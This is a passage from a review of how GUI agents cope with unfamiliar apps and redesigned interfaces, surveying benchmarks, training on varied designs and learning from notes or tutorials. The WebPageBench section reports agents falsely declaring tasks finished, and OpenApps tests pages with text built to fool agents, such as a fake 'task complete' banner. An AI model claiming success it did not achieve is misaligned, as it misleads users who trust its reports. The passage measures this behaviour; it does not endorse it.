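All three explanations assume that the agents did worse because the new apps were unfamiliar. The new apps may also be harder to use, for both agents and people.

Success rates vary widely among the original apps. Joplin and Markor are both note-taking apps from AndroidWorld, but the 13 agents completed 52.1% of the AndroidWorld tasks in Joplin and 28.8% in Markor. That 23-point difference is about twice the average gap between original and new apps.

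Some of the new apps seem to have been hard for every agent. On the AndroidWorld tasks in the music player SicMu Neo, all 13 agents scored exactly 20%, or 3 of 15 attempts, as would be expected if one task always succeeded and the other four always failed. On the seven added tasks in the app Clock You, no agent scored above 28.6%. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain these scores, because the strongest agents should have coped better than the weakest. The apps' designs may be difficult, or, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, the checkers may reject acceptable results.

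Nobody outside the companies knows whether the agents' training included any of these apps. Google Contacts and Google Clock are much better known than Connect You, so a general model's training data probably included more material about them, but it may also have included some of the new apps. Tran and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of robustness across apps and do not claim to have tested strictly unseen ones.

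Unfamiliarity probably explains part of the gap. UI Voyager-4B's advantage on AndroidWorld's own tasks looks like the result of training. In the experiment with 15 and 53 training apps, training on more apps narrowed a similar gap on the same test tasks, so a difference in difficulty could not explain the narrowing. But AnyAppBench does not show how much of the gap unfamiliarity explains. Measuring that would require knowing how often people succeed in each app, or how an agent performs after training on the new apps instead of the original ones.

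### What newer models show

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 are no longer the strongest models, and AnyAppBench's two best-known entrants ran without the extra machinery that has taken other agents to almost 100% on AndroidWorld. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested newer models and also included people. Their benchmark has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, and the tasks are long, with people needing 67.5 steps on average. The participants had basic computer skills and had not met the tasks before. These are the success rates on four of the platforms:

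| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

People did about equally well on every platform, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 95.8% on Linux to 18.8% on iOS. This suggests that the models' uneven skill is not explained by how hard the tasks are for people, a conclusion that AnyAppBench cannot support.

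The results still do not measure the same gap. The tasks and apps differ from platform to platform, although Shen and colleagues revised the tasks to take people a similar number of steps. The models also send their actions in a different format on each platform, so an agent could lose points on iOS because it handles the format badly. Given the uneven performance across platforms, newer models probably also have trouble with some unfamiliar apps, but we cannot infer from it how much Claude Opus 5.5 would lose on AnyAppBench.

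Popular apps are probably the easiest case. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 93.8% on AndroidDaily, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks. The same model completed between 52% and 59% of tasks in AnyAppBench's new apps. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity. Still, a company with an obscure app has reason to test an agent in that app before relying on its score in well-known ones.

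## The same app after its interface changes

An agent can also fail in an app it has used many times if the developers redesign it. To measure how much a redesign alone lowers success, researchers build interface variants, which are versions of one app that do the same things but differ in appearance, layout or controls. The goals and data stay the same, so a drop in success must come from the interface or from chance. The GitLab upgrade changed one control's text, position and code at once. Most experiments change fewer things at a time, which makes it easier to tell which change caused the drop.

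### New colours, fonts and wording

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small web apps: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. A settings file controls their colours, fonts and contents, so making a new version means editing only a few lines. The paper compares eight versions, including the default. Three change the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read handwriting font. Four change the text, using German, very long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or text written to fool an agent, such as a banner saying the task is complete.

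Seven agents attempted fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. A task counts as complete only if all of the app's data match the intended result, so an agent that adds the milk and deletes something else fails. These are the average success rates of four of the agents:

| Agent | Default version | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 78% (default) | 84% (handwriting font) |
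| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% (dark theme) | 82% (German) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% (dark theme) | 43% (handwriting font) |
| Kimi-VL-3B | 21% | 2% (German, and text meant to fool agents) | 29% (black and white) |

The best-known result from this work is that Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, has an average success rate of 63% in one version and 4% in another. Those averages exclude tasks it never completed in any version. Over all fifteen tasks, its average ranges from 2% to 29% across versions.

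The scores of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 varied much less between versions. With fifteen tasks and about three runs of each per version, differences of 6 and 13 points could be mostly chance. Neither model did best in the default version, which also suggests the changes did little to lower their scores.

The drop in UI-TARS's success rate in the dark theme is too large to be chance, but the theme alone does not explain it. In a separate test at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the agent completed 69% of tasks in the default theme and 6% in the dark one. At 1,280 by 720 pixels, it completed 63% and 61%. Testing at only one of these resolutions could therefore mislead a developer about how well the agent copes with dark themes.

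Ullrich and colleagues also tested three popular fonts, three popular colour palettes, and French, German and Spanish text on three to-do list tasks. UI-TARS completed every attempt in nine of the ten versions, but only a third with the font Roboto. Such a large drop from a familiar font would be hard to predict, though three tasks are too few to confirm it.

The versions also affected how the agents failed. Agents got stuck repeating the same actions about 1.5 times per failed run, compared with 0.2 times per successful run. UI-TARS got stuck this way 2.2 times per run in the dark theme and 1.2 times in the default. It also opened an app unrelated to the task in half of its dark-theme runs, compared with 5% of its runs in the default.

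UI-TARS invented fewer actions, meaning commands that the test software does not recognise, in the dark theme, where it failed most. It produced 0.71 per run there, compared with 2.12 in the default and 2.60 with text meant to fool it. Its most common invented actions include "finished()" and "wait()", which are valid commands in the format it learned during training. Part of the count therefore reflects a mismatch between the two formats rather than confusion about the screen.

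*OpenApps* leaves out the hardest kinds of redesign, because none of the eight versions rearranges the steps of a task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that the apps lack the depth of real products and that no automated step checks the tasks for errors.

### Three websites in six designs

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) changes much more. It builds an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on archived pages from different periods of the web. Designs 1 and 2 imitate the early web, designs 3 and 4 the years after it, and design 5 today's sites. Design 6 is a plain, minimal page.

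The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in every design, but the workflow can differ. An old design may put the search box at the bottom of the page and omit a long article's table of contents. A modern one may replace the word "Search" with an icon, or cover the page with an advertisement. People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every design.

The researchers gave the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, different kinds of input. It received the page's code (HTML), its accessibility tree, or a screenshot with a numbered mark on each element, like the pictures that M3A uses. None of these runs involved extra training:

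| Input | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |

The gap between the best and worst designs is 7 to 8 points with text input and 18.8 points with marked screenshots, where the model almost always fails on the oldest designs. Old pages look cluttered, but their code is often simpler than a modern page's, so a model that reads the code has no particular trouble with them.

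A second version of the model, trained to reason at length before answering, showed the same pattern less strongly. Google's Gemma 3 12B did not show it. Its success rate varied by 7.4 points with marked screenshots and 7.2 with page code. With unmarked screenshots, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate looked steady, at 0.3% to 1.3%, but only because the model failed nearly every task.

### Finding the same button on an altered page

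A redesign can break an agent's task planning or only its grounding. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested grounding separately, using 390 steps from the saved web pages of Mind2Web. It displayed each page in four ways: unaltered, with random styles and shuffled buttons, at 70% zoom, and with smaller text.

They also wrote two instructions for each target. A direct instruction names it ("click on the 'Submit' button"), and a relational one describes its position ("click on the button above 'Email'"). The model receives one screenshot and one instruction and has to click inside the target.

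The three models in the test share the same starting point, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and differ only in their later training. On unaltered pages, they hit the target this often:

| Model | Additional training | Direct instruction | Relational instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | A very large collection of GUI data, mostly by imitation | 91.0% | 35.0% |
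| GTA1-7B | The same, then reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks | 92.8% | 65.8% |

Relational instructions lowered scores by 27 to 56 points. These tests changed the instruction rather than the interface, but a redesign can make relational descriptions necessary. If a new version replaces a word with an unlabelled icon, the agent has to identify the target by its shape or by what is next to it. The results also suggest that more GUI training does not automatically help, since UI-TARS did better than its parent model on direct instructions but worse on relational ones.

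Zooming out to 70% reduced accuracy by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model and the kind of instruction. Wang and colleagues saw models click where the target had been at the original size, much as a script with fixed coordinates would.

Restyling the page changed average accuracy very little but changed many individual answers. Out of 4,680 pairs of answers, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by just over one point although 15% of the outcomes changed. For a company that runs the same task every day, a step that worked before the redesign may now fail, and improvements on other pages don't make up for that. If the models choose their answers partly at random, some of these outcomes would have changed even without the restyling.

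The same weakness appears in desktop programs. In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) selected one element in each of 100 Windows screenshots and wrote about 17 valid descriptions of each, using its appearance, position or neighbours. OpenAI's Operator, the most consistent of the 12 models they tested, missed the target for 13.5% of the descriptions, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed it for 20.6% and the weakest model missed it for 77.4%. Rephrasing a description while keeping the same clues caused few misses, about 3% for both Operator and UI-TARS.

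Jandial and colleagues then shrank each screenshot into a smaller window on a desktop background. The program was identical, but Operator's miss rate rose to 33.1% and that of UI-TARS to 38.9%. Resizing a window can therefore make an agent miss more often.

### Text or pixels

The results from the six website designs suggest that text is the steadier input, at least for two of the three models. *OpenApps* reports a similar result. Given a screenshot and the element tree, GPT-4o completed every task in a simple set, in every combination of theme and language tested. Given only the screenshot, it never completed more than 11% of them. However, that gap is mostly due to GPT-4o being bad at pointing at coordinates, because it also failed in the default version.

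*Affora* (Gao, 2026) separated the two kinds of change more cleanly by displaying five kinds of control in sixteen visual themes while keeping their code the same. Restyling alone had little effect. Agents that read the page's code completed 99.5% of the tasks, the same as with a browser's standard controls. Agents that read pixels completed 92%, compared with 94% with the standard controls.

Gao then kept the tasks the same and changed how the controls were built, comparing sixty controls in plain HTML with the same controls from eight widely used component libraries (collections of ready-made buttons, menus and calendars). A mid-range model succeeded in 91% of attempts with plain HTML and in 68% to 87% with the libraries. Some libraries add a menu's choices to the code only after somebody opens the menu, and others leave out whether a control is on or off. In one set of failing cases, correcting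 the controls' descriptions raised success from 43% to 67%, and exposing their choices and states raised it to 90%.

The exact ranking of the libraries is unreliable because Gao works alone, proposes his own set of design rules, and compares each control using only three attempts per library. But the overall spread is wide, so a text-reading agent can fail when a company rebuilds its site with different tools, even if the site looks much the same to users.

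In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual disturbances reduced the success of Claude Computer Use, which picks coordinates from screenshots, by 6.6%, and that of Browser-Use, which selects elements on the page, by 41.4%. Access to the page's elements therefore does not guarantee stable performance. The two agents differ in more than their input, so the comparison cannot show how much text contributed to the loss.

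These results make sense if we treat an agent's input like a locator, which keeps working as long as the interface change doesn't affect the property it depends on. A dark theme changes nearly every pixel but leaves the element tree intact. Switching component libraries may change the tree but leave the app looking much the same, and a full redesign changes both. For an app with a good element tree, text is probably a safer input than screenshots, because companies restyle their apps more often than they rebuild them. An agent that receives both can check one against the other.

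App developers can make either input easier to use. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that interface design alone can substantially affect an agent's performance, and recommends stable layouts, consistent controls and visible states.

### Training on several versions

If redesigns trip agents up, developers could train them on many designs, in the hope that they learn to rely on whatever the designs have in common. Ishmam and Marino tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small text model that read the accessibility tree. They trained copies of it on different sets of designs and measured success on all six:

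| Designs in training | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Design 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training only on the oldest design raised the agent's score on that design by one point and lowered its score on design 5 by nine. The loss grew as the designs became more modern, up to design 5. A company that trains an agent only on the current version of its software may therefore have a worse agent after a redesign than if it had not trained it at all.

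Training on five designs raised success in all of them and in design 6, which the model had not seen. Success in design 6 rose from 23.0% to 29.7%. Each figure comes from 103 test goals attempted three times, so the gain is about seven goals. When training also included design 6, success there reached 38.5%. Training on the other five designs therefore gave a little under half of the gain from training on all six.

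The result does not hold for every model. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length scored 27.9% in design 6 after training on the other five, compared with 29.5% with no training. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 26.2%, but it could barely do the tasks before training, and training on design 5 alone raised its score to 16.5%.

The experiment also added a new set of demonstrations with each design, so the model trained on five designs had about five times as much data as the model trained on one. Varying the designs while keeping the amount of data fixed, as *OpenMobile-2* did with apps, would show how much of the gain comes from variety.

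### Collecting plans instead of recordings

Demonstrations in several designs are expensive. The training set contains 128 goals, and a person recording them in six designs would have to do each one six times. A recording from one design is no use in another, for the same reasons that a script breaks. Ishmam and Marino therefore asked people for plans and left the clicking to an agent:

1. A language model receives a goal and its correct answer, and drafts a plan.
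2. A person tries out the plan in a single design, corrects it and adds checkpoints. The finished plan must not mention anything specific to that design.
3. A "teacher" agent receives the plan and carries out the task in each of the six designs, working out the clicks for itself.
4. A judge discards the runs that failed. Of 768 runs, 757 remained.
5. The smaller model learns to imitate the teacher's runs.

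For a task in the shop, the plan might be to search for a product, pick the right size, place the order and note the confirmation code. These steps apply whether the search box is at the top or bottom of the page. If the shop introduces a seventh design, the teacher can produce new demonstrations from the old plans without further human work, as long as the new workflow still allows the same steps.

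These plans have two advantages over the general lists of steps that made no overall difference in AnyAppBench. A person has checked each one on a working site, and a judge removes the runs in which the plan failed.

The smaller model also learned more than the clicks. In the usual formula for imitation, Ishmam and Marino replaced the teacher's action with the teacher's whole response *y*, which contains its reasoning, its current plan, its notes and its action:

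L = −E[log π(*y* | *h*)]

Here *h* is the history, made up of the current page and the earlier responses. Qwen3-4B averaged 18.5% after training on actions alone in all six designs, below the 20.4% it scored untrained. Training on the whole responses in the same designs raised its average to 37.7%. Varied designs therefore helped only when the examples also contained the teacher's reasons and notes.

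Wang and colleagues also tried varied data, and it did not help. They created up to 25,000 examples with random styles, smaller text and a different zoom, and used them to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B further. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, here 0.042% of the total.

Accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 63.3% to 63.1% after training on 6,500 examples and to 61.4% after 25,000. Zooming out still lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points, although the training included zoomed pages. Training on the same number of ordinary examples from five other datasets didn't help either.

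The training method probably explains much of this difference between the two studies. Ishmam and Marino also found that LoRA gave much worse results than adjusting all the parameters. The training examples differed too, as Wang and colleagues used single clicks, like those in the actions-only training that failed on the six website designs. GTA1, the only one of the three grounding models whose training included reinforcement learning, was by far the best at relational instructions, so models may learn more from rewards for clicking in the right place than from imitation.

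Varied data seems most likely to help when training can change the whole model and the examples contain full solutions. Developers should also mix old and new designs during training, because when Ishmam and Marino trained a model first on design 6 and then on design 1, its success on design 6 fell. All of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that complete fewer than half their tasks, and larger models may respond differently.

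### What happens to stronger models

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VenusBench-Mobile*, tested somewhat stronger agents on phones. They ran 20 tasks in an original setting and four altered ones, including a Chinese-language phone, a dark theme and a tablet. They also calculated a stability rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five settings:

| Agent | Success in the original setting | Range over all five settings | Completed in all five |
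|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with a separate grounding model | 35% | 25% to 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 with a separate grounding model | 40% | 15% to 40% | 5% |
| UI-Venus-72B | 15% | 5% to 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 10% to 20% | 0% |

Gemini completed different tasks in different settings, although its success rate looks fairly steady. If it had always completed the same ones, its stability rate would have been 25%, equal to its success rate in its worst setting. Each of the 20 tasks counts for 5 percentage points, so the 15% represents three tasks and the 5% represents one. The tasks were also hard for these agents from the start.

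*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) introduces BreakingWeb, which alters a website's contents, server, network traffic or displayed page in ways that a competent user can recover from. The task instruction and the success check stay the same. The paper tests newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, working from screenshots alone. Small changes caused the agents to fail many tasks that they completed on the original site. The changes were designed to make tasks harder, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary update would stop such an agent.

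None of these experiments includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which did well on long Linux and Android tasks. In *OpenApps*, the stronger models performed far more consistently than the small ones, so the newest models will probably lose less performance after a redesign than the models in the tables above, though how much less is unknown. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* also points out that most tests of this kind use artificial or short-lived changes, unlike real redesigns.

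### Failures that nobody notices

A script stops with an error when its locator matches nothing. An agent on a changed page can nearly always find something else to click, and it eventually reports that it has finished. If that report is wrong, the user may never find out which task failed.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens on six imitation websites in Russian, including a shop, a rail ticket office and a hotel booking site. Whenever an agent does something meaningful, such as putting an item in the basket, the page writes an event to a log. Each task lists the events it requires, and a program checks the log for them. A rail task, for instance, requires the right two cities, date, train and fare, an item in the basket, and a successful payment.

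The sites can also swap a single control. The hotel site can take the number of guests through a pop-up, plus and minus buttons, a drop-down list or a row of buttons. All four record the same event, so the instruction and the check stay the same. Of the 152 tasks, 65 are originals written by hand and 87 are variants, 82 of which change exactly one control.

This design would allow a direct measurement of the damage from one changed control:

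Δ = (success on the original tasks) − (success on their variants)

The published results combine originals and variants, so nobody can calculate Δ from them yet. They do show how often an agent's claim to have finished matches the log. The table converts the published rates into numbers of tasks out of 152. A harness is the software that shows the model the page and carries out its actions.

| Model and harness | Confirmed by the log | Declared finished | Declared finished but failed | Succeeded without declaring it |
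|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 90 | 152 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Ouroboros | 121 | 132 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 95 | 97 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 125 | 152 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 87 | 70 | 1 | 18 |
| Fara-1.5-9B, screenshots only | 97 | 87 | 12 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenManus declared every task finished but had completed 59% of them. The same model was far more reliable in other harnesses, so the problem lies partly in the surrounding software. With OpenManus, both models declared the task finished at the end of every run, so the declaration gave no information about whether it was.

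With OpenManus, Gemini 3.8 Flash completes 125 of 152 tasks, but the user has to check all 152 to find the 27 failures. With OpenHands it completes only 87, but 69 of the 70 tasks it declares successful are, so the user can trust those 70 and check only the other 82. Rerunning those 82 without checking them is risky, because 18 had succeeded, and repeating a task that placed an order would place it twice.

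The exact numbers are only a rough guide. Each pair ran only once. An agent that declares it has finished may also admit a problem in its message, which would make the failure less silent than it looks here. The log check tests for the required events, so an agent that puts an extra item in the basket may still pass, whereas the check in *OpenApps* would fail it. The failures also include ordinary mistakes on unaltered pages, as well as any caused by a changed control. Still, the pattern agrees with StressWeb, where agents also overstated their successes.

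Scripts also fail silently when a locator matches the wrong element or a self-healing tool picks the wrong replacement. Good scripts use assertions to catch such errors, and an agent's owner can do the same. In the alarm task, a short program could look for the new alarm in the Clock app's database, as a benchmark does. A redesign affects this check only if it also changes how the app stores alarms. On somebody else's website, the agent's owner usually can't access the data, so the check has to go through the interface, for example by opening the list of recent orders. A redesign can break that check too, but if the check's locator then matches nothing, the check stops with an error and somebody knows to look.

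## Learning an unfamiliar app on arrival

Nearly all the experiments so far tested agents in new apps or designs without letting them learn anything there first. But a company that wants an agent to use its own stock-control program can let it practise in the program, read the manual or study recordings of an employee before giving it real work. In test-time adaptation, the agent updates its parameters or notes from a limited amount of such experience. The developers then freeze the agent and test it in the same app on tasks it has not practised. This no longer measures zero-shot transfer, but the success rate after some preparation may be more useful to someone who just wants the work done.

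### What the agent updates and what it learns from

An agent can store what it learns in its parameters, in written notes that the program adds to the model's input, or in procedures, which are lists of steps for one goal with blanks for the values. It can learn from demonstrations, documentation, or its own attempts if something tells it which attempts succeeded. The choice of storage is largely independent of the choice of source. For example, a demonstration can be used to train the parameters or to write notes.

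Changing a model's parameters requires access to the model, powerful hardware and many examples. Notes work even with a closed model that users cannot train, and a person can read, correct or delete them. But the model has to process the notes at each step, and it may ignore or misapply them.

### Notes from exploring

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AppAgent*, had GPT-4 explore an app for up to 40 steps. The agent attempts a task, compares the screens before and after each action, and writes down what each control does. When it later works in the app, the program adds the notes for the controls on the current screen. The researchers also tried notes made from a person's demonstrations and notes that a person had written. They tested all of these on 45 tasks in nine apps, including Gmail, YouTube and Google Maps:

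| Source of the notes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No notes | 48.9% |
| The agent's own exploration | 73.3% |
| Watching demonstrations | 84.4% |
| Written by a person | 95.6% |

With notes written by a person, GPT-4 completed 43 of the 45 tasks, compared with 22 without notes. Its parameters were the same throughout, so most of its failures without notes came from not knowing the app. This supports the explanation, which AnyAppBench did not test, that agents often don't know the workflow in new apps. However, the apps were famous and the tasks were short, with a limit of ten steps. The difference between exploring and watching demonstrations was only five tasks.

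Notes from one app may also help in another. *UI-Mem* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores workflows, smaller skills such as searching for an item, and descriptions of common mistakes. It replaces names and values with blanks so that the notes fit other tasks.

They also use the notes during reinforcement learning, where an agent learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail. In each group of four attempts, some receive full notes, some only the workflow, and some nothing, which makes the group more likely to contain both successes and failures. The program withdraws the notes as the agent improves.

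An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 66.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks without notes and 71.1% with them. It completed 47.6% before training and 53.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When Xiao and colleagues stored raw recordings instead of general templates, the model completed 58.2%. In five apps not used in training, the trained model did at least as well as the starting model, and notes from other apps improved its results further.

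### Revising notes and parameters together

The notes in UI-Mem come from apps the agent practised in before it reached the new one. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CoAdapt-GUI*, also let the agent revise its notes in the new app, and train a small set of added parameters there. Their method has six steps:

1. A language model reads recordings from the training apps and writes workflow entries.
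2. A filter removes entries that contain details of a particular app.
3. When the agent arrives in a new app, the program gives it the entries from training apps in the same Google Play category. If there are none, the agent starts with empty notes.
4. In each round of practice, the agent attempts a task four times with each of up to two versions of the notes, and a program checks the results.
5. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a revision of the notes. The same attempts can also update the added parameters.
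6. After 20 rounds, the program freezes the best version of the notes and the added parameters, and tests the agent on other tasks.

Each entry has four fields. This one, slightly shortened, comes from the note-taking app Markor:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A list has a control for creating an item |
| Procedure | Use that control, clear any placeholder text, enter the name, choose the type, confirm, add the content and save |
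| Failure signs | Placeholder text left in the name, the wrong type or folder, or a report of success before saving |
| Completion check | The item appears in the right place under the exact name, and reopening it shows the content |

The recordings also yield a map of Markor's own screens, including the red button in the bottom-right corner and the placeholder name "my_note". The method keeps this map out of other apps, where it could mislead the agent, but a program enforces only part of this separation. It rejects entries that contain an app's name or internal identifiers. Guo and colleagues only instruct the model to leave out button labels, coordinates and the values used in a task.

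Choosing which version of the notes to try is a balance between proven versions and new ones. The program rates each version with TrueSkill, a system designed for ranking players of games, and picks version *i* with a probability proportional to

exp(μᵢ + σᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the version's rating and σᵢ is the uncertainty of that rating, so a version has a good chance of being selected if it has done well or has hardly been tried. The attempts that inspired a new revision don't count towards its rating, which depends only on later rounds.

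The added parameters form a LoRA adapter, which the program trains with a version of GRPO that compares only attempts at the same task with the same notes. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group of four. Suppose three of four attempts succeed with one version of the notes and one of four with another. If the program compared all eight attempts together, the average would be 0.5, and the attempts with the better notes would have a total advantage of +1. Training would then reinforce the model's choices for an improvement that came from the notes. With separate groups, each version's advantages add up to zero.

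Notes can help the adapter learn by leading to successful attempts, as in a Chrome task where the agent had to solve a maze. All attempts in the first eleven rounds failed, so the adapter had nothing to learn from. In round 6, the language model had proposed notes about dismissing first-launch screens, checking that each action had an effect, and changing strategy after repeated failures. In round 12, one attempt in four succeeded with those notes, while attempts with the original notes still failed.

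### How much the joint method gained

Guo and colleagues ran two tests. The first uses the new-app test of AndroidWorld-Generalization, where Gu and colleagues had already measured a little practice with parameter updates alone. Its 48 final tasks are new instances of the practised templates. The second test, AndroidWorld Plus, is harder because the templates in the final test differ from those in practice. It has 105 final tasks in apps that were absent from the first stage of training:

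| What the agent uses or updates | Practised templates | New templates | New templates, known category | New templates, new category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Notes from other apps, never revised | 28.8% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Parameters only | 37.5% | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Notes only | 35.0% | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Notes and parameters | 45.0% | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

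Updating both gave the best result everywhere. On practised templates, the gain over updating parameters alone was 7.5 points, or fewer than four of the 48 tasks. Guo and colleagues averaged their own method's results over five runs, but took the 27.1% and 37.5% from the earlier work without repeating the experiments.

Parameter updates helped more than notes did on practised templates, but much less than notes did on new ones. This is probably because practice trains the model on particular tasks, while a note such as "reopen the item and check it" applies to many. The two tests started from different models, so their results are not directly comparable.

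On new templates, updating both produced about 15 more successes than no adaptation, but only two or three of these were in new categories, where the gain of 4.9 points could easily be chance. Some of the new templates in known categories are also close to the practised ones. For example, 18 of the 54 tasks in known categories are in the phone's settings, where the agent practised switching Bluetooth on and off and every final task involved switching Wi-Fi on or off.

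Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, and it is a far stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter agent in the second test. Some of the benefit may therefore come from Claude's general knowledge of software rather than from the agent's own experience. Asking Claude for advice without showing it the agent's attempts would reveal how much.

### Turning tutorials into tested skills

Many specialised programs come with official tutorials, but these often leave out steps that seem obvious to a person, and they cover only part of the software. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns these tutorials into skills that an agent can reuse, without changing the model's parameters. Fu, Yao and colleagues tested the method on 169 tasks in six programs from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software.

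A vision-language model first reads the tutorials and extracts knowledge cards and skills. Knowledge cards hold facts, such as why data on the orbit of the International Space Station go out of date in the astronomy program Celestia. Each skill lists a goal, its preconditions, the values to fill in, the steps, and the expected effects. In one skill for ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, the agent opens the File menu, chooses "Fetch by ID", selects a database, types an identifier and presses Fetch. The molecule should then appear in the list of models, and the log should record it.

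In the replay stage, an agent tries each skill in the real program, fills in missing steps, and has a model check the screenshots and the record of actions for the expected effects. A skill that fails three times is discarded. In the exploration stage, the agent looks for skills related to those that worked. From a skill that makes a molecule's surface solid, it might look for a possible next step, such as adjusting the surface's transparency, or an alternative, such as displaying the surface as dots. It can also look for ways to prepare the inputs a skill needs. Every proposed skill must pass replay before entering the library.

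For each task, the agent receives at most two skills and one card. These are the average success rates, with each of the six programs counting equally:

| Model | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.4% | 45.3% |

The average gain is 19.45 points. Fu and colleagues added the stages one at a time for GPT-5.5 to find out which one produced the gain. Knowledge cards and untested skills from the tutorials raised its success rate to 25.9%, and replay raised it to 29.9%. Exploration increased the number of skills from 467 to 997 and raised the success rate to 48.2%. Most of the gain came from skills the agents found by exploring, with the tutorials as a starting point. Giving GPT-5.5 relevant passages of the original tutorials raised its success rate only to 24.6%.

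The benefit depends heavily on the program and the model. In GRASS GIS, a program for working with maps, GPT-5.5's score rose from 12.8% to 49.0%, while Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 17.6% to 14.7% with the same library. In Lean, where the tasks are mathematical proofs, GPT-5.5 went from solving one of the 26 tasks to solving two. It probably struggled more with the mathematics than with the interface.

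A library is also not clearly better than training. *TutorialGUI* lists a published result of 55.2% for a specially trained 9-billion-parameter model in the same six programs, although the model's developers used a different test procedure. None of the comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may need less help.

### Forgetting old apps

An agent that trains its parameters on one app after another can become worse in the earlier ones, because the training measures only the current app. If *g* is the gradient for the new app and η is the size of a training step, the step changes the loss on an old app by approximately

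ΔL_old ≈ −η ⟨∇L_old, g⟩

The term in brackets measures how closely the gradients for the two apps align. If they point in opposite directions, the loss on the old app rises and the agent performs worse on it.

In *Selective Knowledge Control for Continual Learning of GUI Agents over Application Streams*, Shang, Shu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on eight desktop programs in turn. Its success rate in the video player VLC fell from 37.3% just after it trained there to 21.6% six programs later, then recovered to 31.4% after the last program, Chrome. In the email program Thunderbird, it rose from 42.2% to 53.3% over the later stages. Later training can therefore damage, restore or improve skill in an earlier program.

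Developers can mix old tasks into the new training, penalise changes to parameters that mattered earlier, or train a separate adapter for each program. After three programs, these methods gave overall success rates of 45.7%, 46.3% and 42.7% respectively, compared with 37.7% for plain training. Shang and colleagues reached 50.3% by tracking which of the model's neurons were most active in each program. Their method freezes protected neurons that the new program does not use, and allows only changes at right angles to the earlier ones in neurons that both old and new programs use. After all eight programs, their method's advantage over plain training was 5.4 points.

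Forgetting can also affect grounding. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-AC*, describe models that continue to click confidently where a button would have been in an earlier layout. Their remedy changes how reinforcement learning treats two kinds of click. For each instruction, the model makes four attempts, and p̂ is the share that land close enough to the target. The method multiplies the penalty for a confident miss by

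w = 1 + 0.2(1 − p̂)

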